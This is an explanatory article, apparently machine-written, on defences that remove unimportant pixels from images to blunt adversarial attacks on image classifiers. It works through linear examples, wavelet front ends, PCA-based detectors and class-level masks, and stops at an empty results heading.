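# Removing unimportant pixels as a defence against adversarial images

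## Adversarial examples, pixel importance and pixel removal

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and scores every label on a fixed list. It predicts the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier predicts the wrong label. The alteration can be too slight for a person to see. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fooled a well-known classifier, Inception v3, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

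One family of defences removes pixels, on the reasoning that a classifier needs only part of a picture. To recognise a dog, for example, it may rely on the head and make little use of the lawn behind. An attacker can alter the lawn too. If much of the attack is there, deleting or scrambling the lawn should undo the attack and leave the dog recognisable. The simplest form of this defence also takes little computation, because it doesn't require retraining the classifier.

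### Definition and budgets

Take a clean image, meaning one that no attacker has altered, and write it as a list $x$ of $n$ numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Let $C(x)$ be the predicted label and $y$ the correct one. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, and $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$C(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n .$$

These conditions mean that the prediction is wrong, the perturbation stays within a budget $\epsilon$, and the result is still a valid image. A targeted attack must also produce a particular wrong label $t$, so that $C(x+\delta)=t$.

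What the budget permits depends on how one measures the size of $\delta$. The L0 measure counts the pixels that differ at all. L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value. For a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, some simple changes come out as follows:

| Change to the image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
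| 100 pixels change by 0.1 each | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All 10,000 pixels change by 0.01 each | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |

Every row fits within an L2 budget of 1. Only the change that covers the whole picture fits within an L-infinity budget of 0.01, and only the single flipped pixel fits within an L0 budget of 1. The choice of budget matters a good deal for pixel removal, because an attack under a tight L0 budget changes only a few pixels, and a defence that finds them can remove the attack completely. Under an L-infinity budget the attacker may alter every pixel, so removing the background still leaves any changes made to the object.

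### Common attacks

Most attacks rely on a gradient. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and its gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

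$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. In their ImageNet demonstration $\epsilon$ was .007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and it worked because a great many tiny changes add up.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes it as starting at a random point within the budget, taking many small gradient steps, and moving the image back inside the budget after each one. IFGSM, an older iterative version of FGSM, is much the same but has no random start.

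DeepFool looks for the smallest change to an image, measured in L2 norm, that changes its label. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary between labels, and repeats until the label changes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that, on the GoogLeNet classifier, the perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM.

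The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) also seeks a small perturbation, by minimising $\|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$. The function $f$ is zero or negative exactly when the classifier gives the target label, and a search over the constant $c$ balances the two terms. The L0 version repeatedly finds pixels that have little effect on the classifier's output and fixes them at their original values, until only a small set can still change. At least one standard attack therefore excludes pixels with little effect from its perturbation, which counts against the idea that attacks work by changing unimportant pixels.

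### Three ways to score pixels

An importance map scores every pixel or region for a given label. Defences build these maps in several ways, and the resulting maps measure slightly different things.

The input gradient takes the least computation of the measures of pixel importance. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) obtains it from a single backward pass. It is the derivative of a label's score with respect to each pixel, so it measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in that pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributes to the score. For example, if the score has levelled off with respect to a pixel, the gradient there is near zero, even though blacking the pixel out might lower the score a lot. Gradient maps also tend to be noisy.

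Class activation maps work on a coarser grid. Inside a convolutional network, each layer produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the picture a learned pattern appears. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the recipe for the common variant, Grad-CAM. One takes the gradient of the label's score with respect to each feature map of a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, then averages each map's gradients over its area to get a single weight, and finally adds up the maps with those weights and keeps only the positive values:

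$$M=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big),\qquad w_k=\text{mean over positions of }\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k}.$$

Here $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $S$ is the label's score. The result marks regions that support the label, but only at the resolution of the chosen layer, so it cannot separate one pixel from its neighbour.

Occlusion is the most direct of these tests. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square over the picture and watching the classifier's output. *Grad-CAM* (2016) records the difference between the original score and the score with the region masked at each position. A drop in the score means the region was evidence for the label, while a rise may mean it was evidence for another label. The size of the mask affects the map, and *Grad-CAM* tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide before choosing 35 as a fair compromise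 between sharpness and smoothness. The method requires one run of the network for every position of the square.

Computing any of these maps requires a label. A defence has no access to the correct label and will typically use the predicted one, which is wrong on a successfully attacked image.

### Clean importance and attacked importance

Suppose a photograph shows a dog, with plain sky in the upper right corner. Covering the corner barely changes the score for "dog", so the corner's clean importance, its contribution to the prediction on the clean image, is close to zero. An attacker then adds a pattern to the corner that raises the score for "traffic light" until it becomes the prediction. Covering the corner now returns the prediction to "dog". Although the dog itself hasn't changed, the corner's attacked importance, its contribution to the prediction on the adversarial image, is very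 high.

The defence receives only the adversarial image. If it computes an importance map from that image and deletes the lowest-scoring pixels, it will keep the corner and may well delete part of the dog.

*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examines perturbations too small to see. It presents class activation maps of clean ImageNet images and their adversarial counterparts, for both the true label and the attacker's target label. In one example, a C&W attack changes the prediction from "badger" to "computer". The attack weakens the region that most supported "badger" in the clean image and strengthens the region that supports "computer".

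They also measured the overlap by dividing the L2 norm of the perturbation within the strongest 30% of a map by the L2 norm of the whole perturbation. A perturbation of uniform strength would score about $\sqrt{0.3}\approx 0.55$. Over 5,000 images, IFGSM scored lowest of the four attacks they compared, as expected for a method that alters every pixel, and an attack built to produce clustered perturbations scored highest. In the C&W examples, the perturbations that mainly lowered the true label's score fell on the regions that supported that label in the clean image. This is awkward for the defence because, if the pattern holds generally, a substantial part of a C&W perturbation lies on pixels that the classifier uses.

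### Removing a pixel

A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid, so removing a pixel means replacing its value with one that no longer carries the original information. Possible replacements include zero (black), the average colour, random noise, a neighbouring pixel's value, a blurred version of the region, and inpainting, in which an algorithm fills the gap based on its surroundings.

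The choice of what replaces the removed pixels has large effects. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet pictures and gave the results to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier. With patches missing, it labelled a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. The label was wrong even when they removed the least salient patches first. Across many pictures, the predictions shifted towards a few labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", and once a quarter of the picture was gone they bore little relation to its content. The network was apparently responding to the pattern of black squares. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that replacing pixels with a fixed value does not necessarily remove information, because the mask has a shape of its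 own. It suggests blurring or inpainting instead, but acknowledges that the field has no agreed best method.

A defence can therefore choose exactly the right pixels to remove and still end up with the wrong label. Occlusion maps have the same problem, since a grey square may change the score by looking odd as well as by hiding something. Blurring and inpainting are less conspicuous, but they use nearby pixels, and if the attacker has altered those too, some of the perturbation can carry over into the filled region.

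Jain and colleagues found that retraining the ResNet on pictures with half the patches missing at random made its predictions much steadier under removal. Using a vision transformer instead also helped. This kind of network cuts the picture into patches and handles each one as a separate unit, or token. It can run with some tokens left out, so it needs no replacement value, and the one they tested mostly kept its original predictions even with large parts of the picture gone.

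### What the defence has to show

The case for pixel removal rests on three claims, and an experimenter can test each separately.

1. *The attack depends on pixels of low clean importance.* An experimenter who holds both versions of a picture can put the clean values back at those pixels alone and see whether the correct label returns.
2. *The defence can find those pixels from the attacked image alone.* Here the test is to compare the pixels that the rule selects on the adversarial image with the pixels it would have selected on the clean one.
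3. *The attacker cannot succeed through the kept pixels*, the ones that the defence passes on to the classifier unchanged.

Xu and colleagues ran a test similar to the restoring test. They undid the perturbation in one 13-by-13-pixel region at a time and recorded how much the scores for the true and target labels changed. For C&W, undoing the perturbation tended to change the scores most in the regions where it was strongest, but this link was weaker for IFGSM. A defence could not use this procedure because it requires the clean pixel values.

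### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In a fixed attack, the experimenter makes adversarial images against the bare classifier and only afterwards passes them through the defence. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used such attacks to test a related method, which detects adversarial images by checking whether coarsening the colours or smoothing the picture changes the prediction. Against eleven attacks made without knowledge of the defence, the method caught 98% of successful adversarial images on handwritten digits and 85% on two sets of photographs. They left robustness against an adaptive attacker for further investigation.

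Results of this kind can help show whether an attack used unimportant pixels and whether the defence found them. They cannot show whether an attacker could succeed by changing only the kept pixels, because a fixed attack is not designed to do this. Its perturbation follows the gradient of the undefended classifier, and if removing pixels makes the attack fail, that shows only that this particular perturbation needed the removed pixels. Another perturbation of the same size, placed entirely on the kept pixels, might have worked just as well.

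An adaptive attack looks for that other perturbation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the stated threat model, including its budget. Against pixel removal, the attacker can confine the perturbation to pixels that the rule will keep, or shape it to shift the importance map so that the rule keeps the wrong pixels. Removal steps that are random or have no usable gradient make the search harder, but attackers have techniques for both.

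The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends running several attacks and counting the best one for each image. For example, if two attacks each fool a different half of the test set, averaging their results gives a robust accuracy of 50%, while counting the best attack per image gives zero.

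The adaptive attacks used to test a defence may be weak. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading machine-learning conferences, although the designers of almost all of them had run adaptive tests. A common fault in these tests was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a better attack can lower.

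## Why pixels of little use on clean images can carry an attack

A pixel's contribution to a prediction depends on its value and on how strongly the classifier responds to it. An attacker's gain from changing the pixel depends mainly on that response and on how much the attack budget allows the pixel to change. A pixel can therefore contribute almost nothing to the prediction on a clean image and still be worth attacking. For a linear classifier, simple arithmetic gives the exact size of this effect.

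### A linear example

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i .$$

Suppose a picture of a dog has 1,000 pixels, and a positive score means "dog" while a negative score means "cat". Pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white), with mid-grey at 0, so the attacker has room to lower every pixel. Ten heavy pixels have weight 1 and clean value 0.5. The other 990, the light pixels, have weight 0.05 and clean value 0.01.

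On the clean picture, the heavy pixels contribute $10\times 1\times 0.5=5$ to the score and the light ones contribute $990\times 0.05\times 0.01=0.495$, or 9% of the total of 5.495.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$ does best to lower every pixel by $\epsilon$, since all the weights are positive. This lowers the score by $10\epsilon$ through the heavy pixels and $49.5\epsilon$ through the light ones, so the light pixels account for 83% of the shift. The label flips once the total shift of $59.5\epsilon$ exceeds the clean score of 5.495, at an $\epsilon$ of about 0.092. If a defence sets the light pixels to mid-grey before classifying, the clean score drops only to 5, but the attacker's shift drops to $10\epsilon$, so the label doesn't flip until $\epsilon$ passes 0.5.

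With a budget of 0.12, for instance, the attack takes the undefended score from 5.495 to −1.645, which means "cat". After deletion, the same attacked picture scores 3.8, which means "dog". An attacker who knows about the deletion can do no better, because the original attack already lowers each kept pixel by the full 0.12. An L-infinity budget applies to each pixel separately, so leaving the deleted pixels unchanged doesn't allow larger changes to the kept ones.

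The defence can also find the light pixels from the attacked picture. Ranking pixels by gradient works because the gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, which is the same for every picture. Ranking them by contribution works too, since each heavy pixel still contributes 0.38 after the attack and each light one −0.0055. Together, though, the light pixels now contribute −5.445, which is larger in size than the heavy pixels' 3.8. If the light pixels all lay in one part of the picture, a map that scores whole regions by the size of their effect could rank that part first, and a defence using the map would then keep the wrong pixels.

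### When deletion helps

The example follows a general rule. Divide the pixels into a kept set $K$ and a deleted set $D$. Write $S_K$ and $S_D$ for what each set contributes to the clean score of the correct label, and $W_K$ and $W_D$ for the sum of the absolute weights in each set. Provided that no pixel reaches the end of its range, the L-infinity change needed to flip the label is

$$\epsilon_{\text{before}}=\frac{S_K+S_D}{W_K+W_D},\qquad \epsilon_{\text{after}}=\frac{S_K}{W_K}.$$

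Multiplying out the inequality $\epsilon_{\text{after}}>\epsilon_{\text{before}}$ and cancelling the common term leaves

$$\frac{S_D}{W_D}<\frac{S_K}{W_K}.$$

Deletion helps when the deleted pixels hold less clean evidence per unit of weight than the kept ones, provided the kept pixels give the correct label by themselves ($S_K > 0$). In the example, the ratio is 0.01 for the deleted pixels and 0.5 for the kept ones.

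A low contribution from each deleted pixel isn't enough to meet this condition. Suppose the light pixels had a clean value of 0.6 instead of 0.01. Each would contribute 0.03 to the score, far below the 0.5 from each heavy pixel, so a map of contributions would still mark them for deletion. But deleting them would make the label easier to flip, reducing the change needed from 0.583 to 0.5.

In a linear classifier, the worst attack of size $\epsilon$ reduces pixel $i$'s contribution to the score from $w_ix_i$ to $w_ix_i-\epsilon|w_i|$. This is positive only if $x_i$ has the same sign as its weight and is larger than $\epsilon$ in size. The size of the weight affects how much the pixel helps or hurts, but not whether it helps. A gradient map ranks pixels by their weights and a contribution map ranks them by $w_ix_i$, so neither ranks them by their contribution under attack.

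### The same deletion under L2 and L0 budgets

An L2 attacker has a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change and does best to change each pixel in proportion to its weight. In the example, flipping the label means lowering each heavy pixel by about 0.44 and each light one by only 0.022. The light pixels' share of the shift is now their share of the *squared* weights, which is 20%. But the attacker's leverage is the Euclidean length of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, so deleting the light pixels lowers it by only about 10%. Deleting them also removes 9% of the evidence, which nearly cancels the benefit.

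| | All 1,000 pixels | Ten heavy pixels only |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 5.495 | 5 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 59.5 | 10 |
| L-infinity change needed | 0.092 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean length of the weights | 3.532 | 3.162 |
| L2 change needed | 1.556 | 1.581 |
| Pixels needed if each can move by 1 | 6 | 6 |

The light pixels hardly matter under an L0 budget. An attacker who can change each pixel by 1 will choose the heavy ones, and needs six of them whether or not the light pixels are deleted. (After deletion, changing five brings the score to exactly zero, and changing a sixth makes it negative.) Using only light pixels, the attacker would need 110.

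Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, tested the same contrast on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey pictures of handwritten digits. They trained linear classifiers to tell 1s from 7s, then repeatedly set the third of the remaining weights that were smallest in magnitude to zero and retrained. In a linear classifier, giving a pixel zero weight has the same effect as deleting it from every picture. As the weights became sparser, accuracy under an L-infinity attack of size 0.1 tended to rise, but the average L2 change needed to flip a label stayed about the same or fell slightly. After the first round of pruning, that average went from 2.010 to 2.001, as measured with DeepFool.

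In deep networks, by contrast, Guo and colleagues found that moderate pruning raised robustness under both kinds of budget, while extreme pruning could lower it. One convolutional network that had lost 99% of its weights fell from 79% to 68% accuracy under FGSM. Because the pruned weights were spread throughout the network, these results are only indirect evidence about deleting pixels.

### Weak pixels that are useful together

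In the linear example the light pixels supplied little of the clean score even as a group. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analysed a case where weak inputs are individually almost useless but together supply the best evidence available. The label $y$ in their model is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are noisy numbers whose average leans slightly towards the label:

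$$x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1).$$

With 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of any one feature matches the label about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, so the average's expected value is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is correct more than 99% of the time. The average therefore predicts the label better than the strong feature does.

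An L-infinity attacker can reverse the average of the weak features by shifting each one by $2\eta=0.06$ towards the wrong label. The average is then three standard deviations on the wrong side, and a classifier that relies on it is correct less than 1% of the time. The shift is far too small to change the sign of the strong feature, which is 1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this trade-off in their model. If a classifier is correct on at least $1-\delta$ of clean inputs, its robust accuracy against an attacker with $\epsilon\ge 2\eta$ is at most

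$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The proof uses the fact that the attacker can make the weak features look exactly as they would under the opposite label, so the attacker can use whatever a classifier learns from them to mislead it. Deleting all the weak features and relying on the strong one gives 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

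Deletion therefore reduces accuracy here, which it hardly did in the first example. An occlusion test that covers one weak feature at a time would show almost no change in the score and mark each one as unimportant, but deleting all of them would raise the error rate from under 1% to 5%. Measuring this loss of accuracy requires testing the deleted pixels as a group.

Two later papers dispute how well this model applies to real pictures. In an appendix, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attacker in a two-feature version of the model does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's own definition. The objection has some force, because when the strong feature already has the wrong sign, reversing the weak one makes both features point to the other label, and the result looks like an ordinary member of that class. *A Closer Look at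 Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measures how far apart differently labelled images lie and argues from the results that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification. If so, better training might produce classifiers that have both. Neither objection rules out that ordinary training spreads weight over many weak pixels, which is the part of the argument that pixel removal relies on.

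Tsipras and colleagues looked for that pattern in a linear classifier trained to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label. They suggest that some of this weight comes from small correlations that appear by chance in a finite training set. An L-infinity attack of size 0.2, on pixel values from 0 to 1, reduced test accuracy from 92.10% to 14.95%.

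They compared this with adversarial training, which attacks the training pictures at each step and fits the classifier to the altered pictures. The resulting classifier gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by $\epsilon$. This is close to the pixel-by-pixel rule derived above, but uses an average over many pictures instead of a single pixel value. On the training pictures, the classifier's accuracy was 94.05% clean and 76.05% under attack. The published test figures, 70.05% clean and 74.65% under attack, look like a misprint, because a worst-case attack on a linear classifier can't raise its accuracy.

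They also tried leaving out the weak pixels from the start. They ranked the pixels by their correlation with the label and trained classifiers on only the highest-ranked ones, using standard training. With few pixels, these classifiers were more robust than those produced by adversarial training. As they added more of the weakly correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This is good evidence that deletion can help a linear classifier under an L-infinity budget. The selection used the training set and was the same for every picture, so an attacker couldn't influence it, as they could if the defence selected pixels from each incoming picture.

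### Keeping the largest coefficients

Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, studied a defence that chooses what to delete from each incoming picture, but deletes wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A wavelet transform expresses a picture of $N$ pixels as a weighted sum of $N$ fixed patterns, most of which cover only a small area. The coefficients are the weights. In ordinary pictures a few coefficients are large and most are close to zero. The defence, which they call a sparsifying front end, keeps the $K$ largest, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the picture.

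The reasoning is similar to that of the linear example. The discarded coefficients hold little of the clean picture, but an attacker who can change every pixel slightly can put part of the perturbation into each of them. After the defence discards them, only the part of the perturbation in the $K$ kept patterns reaches the classifier.

The attacker might respond by changing which coefficients are largest. Marzi and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. Let $\lambda$ be the size of the smallest kept coefficient on the clean picture, and let $M$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any one pattern. A perturbation of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel can change a coefficient by at most $\epsilon M$. The kept coefficients therefore stay above $\lambda-\epsilon M$, and the discarded ones, which start at zero if the picture is exactly sparse, stay below $\epsilon M$. The defence keeps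 the same set as on the clean picture whenever

$$\lambda>2\epsilon M .$$

Patterns confined to a small area have a small $M$, which is one reason for choosing wavelets over patterns that cover the whole picture.

Under this condition, and if the classifier's weights behave like independent random numbers centred on zero, the front end reduces the effect of a fixed attack to about $K/N$ of its original size. If the attacker knows about the front end, this fraction is at most $K/N$ times a power of $\log N$, under further assumptions about the patterns and the weights. These results depend heavily on the assumption of random weights. In the linear example, the defence kept 1% of the pixels but the attacker kept 17% of the original leverage, because the kept pixels were the ones with large weights. Training may well produce the same kind of match between strong parts of the picture and large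 weights.

Marzi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, and the attack had an L-infinity budget of 0.25. The front end kept 2% of the coefficients, and they retrained the classifier on images that had passed through it.

| Attack | No front end | Front end keeping 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Designed without regard to the front end | 0% | 97.31% |
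| Designed with knowledge of the front end | 0% | 94.62% |

Knowing about the defence gave the attacker a small advantage here, unlike in the linear example. Each wavelet pattern covers several pixels, so discarding some patterns changes the best direction to move each pixel's value, and the informed attacker can allow for this.

The 94.62% figure may still be somewhat high. The informed attack assumes that the defence keeps the same coefficients as on the clean picture, and Marzi and colleagues found that the condition for this held only approximately. When they kept a larger share of the coefficients, the informed attack did less damage than the uninformed one because it targeted the wrong patterns. They note that an iterative attack could easily do better, but they did not test one because keeping that many coefficients gives little protection anyway.

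Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) extended the argument to neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*. Many networks use units that either pass their input on or output zero. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function of the picture, with weights that depend on which units are on. A perturbation can therefore affect the output both through the linear shift already described, which the front end reduces, and by switching units. They show that few units switch when each step of an attack is small enough, so the linear analysis is a fair approximation for that step. An attacker may sometimes do better to make the whole allowed change in one step and switch as many units as possible, a case the linear analysis doesn't cover.

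### The border of MNIST digits

An MNIST digit sits near the middle of a 28 by 28 pixel grid, surrounded by a black margin. Pixel values usually run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and most pixels near the edge are 0 in almost every image. A pixel with value 0 adds nothing to a linear score, whatever its weight, so deleting these pixels has almost no effect on the scores of clean images.

Training has almost no influence on those weights. Gradient descent adjusts a weight according to the derivative of the loss $J$ with respect to it, which for a linear classifier is

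$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial s}\,x_i .$$

If $x_i$ is zero in every training picture, this derivative is always zero and the weight stays at its starting value, which is often a small random number. If the pixel is non-zero in only a few pictures, its weight gets only a few corrections. These leftover weights shrink only if the training procedure pushes all weights towards zero, as some do. The attacker can then raise a border pixel from 0 to $\epsilon$ and shift the score by $\epsilon w_i$. Since a black pixel can only get brighter, this helps the attacker only where the weight has the right sign, which is about half of the border if the starting weights are random.

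The argument applies directly to linear classifiers and fully connected networks, in which every pixel has its own weights in the first layer. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so training on the digit also sets the filters applied to the border. A later layer with separate weights for each position could still contain untrained weights, but their effect is harder to predict.

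### A detector that relied on the border

In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) came across a similar effect while trying to detect adversarial images. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of pictures varies, called principal components, and sorts them from most to least variation. Any picture is then a sum of these components, each multiplied by a coefficient. They also "whitened" the coefficients, dividing each one by the typical spread of the training pictures along its direction.

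Their detector computes the variance of the whitened coefficients for only the late components, those along which clean pictures vary least. For MNIST, they used the 700th to the 784th, which is the last. A high variance suggests an attack. They measured success by the probability that an adversarial picture gets a higher value than a clean one, so guessing would score 50%. On MNIST, the detector scored 100% against both FGSM and an iterative attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it scored 100% against FGSM and 92.8% against the iterative attack.

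Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade the detector by repeating the iterative attack with an added penalty that kept the variance within one standard deviation of the clean average. This attack produced no adversarial images on MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that adversarial images put abnormal emphasis on the late components, but allowed that future attacks might get past the detector.

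Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reproduced the effect on MNIST with their own, stronger attack and then looked for its cause. The last 74 components account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation in the training pictures, and they lie mostly on the border pixels. A typical attack makes some of those pixels slightly brighter than black, which almost never happens in a clean digit. The detector was picking up this difference, since most of the 85 coefficients it used for MNIST are among those 74.

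This also explains why some of the detector's readings were so extreme. Whitening divides by the spread of the clean images, so where that spread is almost zero, even a faint grey pixel produces an enormous coefficient. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that every FGSM image on MNIST lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

Carlini and Wagner suggested that an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border pixels unchanged. They tested a slightly different attack, which changed only the first $k$ components of the image. This should have nearly the same effect, because the last components lie mostly on the border. The attack produced adversarial digits that the detector missed. The earlier attempt at evasion probably failed because its search kept changing the late components and then had to undo those changes, whereas the new attack never changed them.

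The same experiments tested deletion as a defence. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal had proposed keeping only the first components of each picture and training a fully connected network on those. If attacks depended on the late components, an attacker confined to the early ones should need a much larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such networks, keeping between 9 and 784 components, and attacked each with full knowledge of the defence. The most robust network kept 25 components, and fooling it took nearly three times the average L2 change needed to fool the network that kept all 784. Even so, it was easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network.

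Carlini and Wagner then gave a convolutional network pictures rebuilt from the early components alone, and found it no more robust than the same kind of network on the original pictures. The untrained weights described above would explain this difference from the fully connected network. In the fully connected network, each late component has its own weights, which training hardly changes because the clean coefficients are almost zero. Deleting those components stops the weights from affecting the output, which can help even under an L2 budget if the weights are large enough. The convolutional network has far fewer such weights to remove. Carlini and Wagner did not test this explanation.

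When Carlini and Wagner repeated their comparison on CIFAR-10, they no longer found a detectable difference between clean and adversarial pictures in how much they used each component. This conflicts with the high scores that Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported on the same photographs, but Hendrycks and Gimpel used weaker attacks, which tend to change a picture more than they need to. They also measured the variance of whitened coefficients, while Carlini and Wagner compared the average size of unwhitened ones. The detector may well catch crude attacks on photographs, but the evidence doesn't support the broader claim that adversarial perturbations naturally collect in directions that clean pictures barely use.

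*Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) still starts from that claim. It applies PCA to CIFAR-10 but keeps the late components, arguing that they hold useful information. Its detector uses the components to change each incoming image slightly and flags the image if the predicted label changes. The paper reports good results against an attack that had broken simpler PCA defences.

The border of MNIST images is an unusually easy case for deletion because the same pixels are unimportant in almost every picture, so a defender can list them before any attack. In photographs, the same position may show empty sky in one picture and a dog's head in the next, so a defence has to choose the pixels separately for each picture.

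## Blocking the regions that are attacked but not used

*Spatially Correlated Patterns in Adversarial Images* (Chattopadhyay, Yip and colleagues, 2020) proposes a defence that chooses which pixels to block once for each class of picture, a compromise between one list for the whole dataset and a new choice for every picture. The defence finds positions that an attack changes but the classifier does not use, and blocks them in every picture of the class. This is the simplest version of the idea behind pixel removal. In the paper's experiments, the defence brought a large gain on only one of four datasets, and that gain has other possible explanations.

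### Two regions and four sets

The method works on a pair of classes. The source class is the true label of the pictures, and the target class is the wrong label that the attack produces. For each pair there are two regions, each with its own threshold:

$$\mathrm{RoI}=\{k:\mathrm{corr}(x_k,\hat y)\ge\delta_1\},\qquad \mathrm{RoA}=\{k:\mathrm{corr}(x_k,\bar y)\ge\delta_2\}.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the correct label and $\bar y$ the wrong one. The Region of Importance (RoI) contains the pixels with enough influence on the correct label, and the Region of Attack (RoA) contains those with enough influence on the wrong one.

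In practice, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replace these correlations with simpler measurements. For the RoI, they compute a class activation map and keep the pixels that score above $\delta_1$. For the RoA, they make an adversarial version of the image and keep the pixels that changed by more than $\delta_2$. The second measurement is questionable because a pixel can change a lot with little effect on the label.

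The two regions can overlap, so they divide the picture into four sets. $U$ stands for utility, $V$ for vulnerability, and a bar means "not".

| | Attack changes the pixel | Attack leaves it mostly alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier uses the pixel** | $UV$ | $U\bar V$ |
| **Classifier makes little use of it** | $\bar U V$ | $\bar U\bar V$ |

The defence blocks $\bar U V$, the pixels that are attacked but not used. It keeps $UV$, the pixels that are both attacked and used, so an attacker can still exploit them.

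Part of the motivation comes from earlier work on features, where a feature is any number computed from the picture. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that $\mathbb E[y f(x)]\ge\rho$ for some positive $\rho$. It is robustly useful if some agreement survives the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

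Features that are useful but not robust help the classifier on clean pictures and mislead it under attack. Chattopadhyay and colleagues want to find the same division among pixels, but the pixels in $\bar U V$ are a poor match for these features. Removing a useful feature lowers accuracy, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, whereas $\bar U V$ is supposed to contain pixels that the classifier does not need.

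### From single pictures to a class mask

The pipeline has three stages:

1. **Segregation** finds the RoI and RoA of each picture in the class and then combines them into one RoI and one RoA for the class.
2. **Isolation** divides the class-level picture into the four sets. A third threshold, $\theta$, decides which positions belong to $\bar U V$. The resulting mask is called a blob.
3. **Neutralization** sets every pixel in the blob to 0 or 1, in every picture of the class. The classifier is the original one, without retraining.

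The paper describes the combining step as a union of the individual regions when it explains the method, but as a pixel-by-pixel average when it reports the results. A union would include a position that mattered in only one picture, while an average gives more weight to positions that matter in many.

A class mask makes sense only if the objects sit in roughly the same place in each picture, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge. However, an attacker cannot change the mask by altering the picture, which is a clear advantage over masks computed for each image at test time.

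### Results on four datasets

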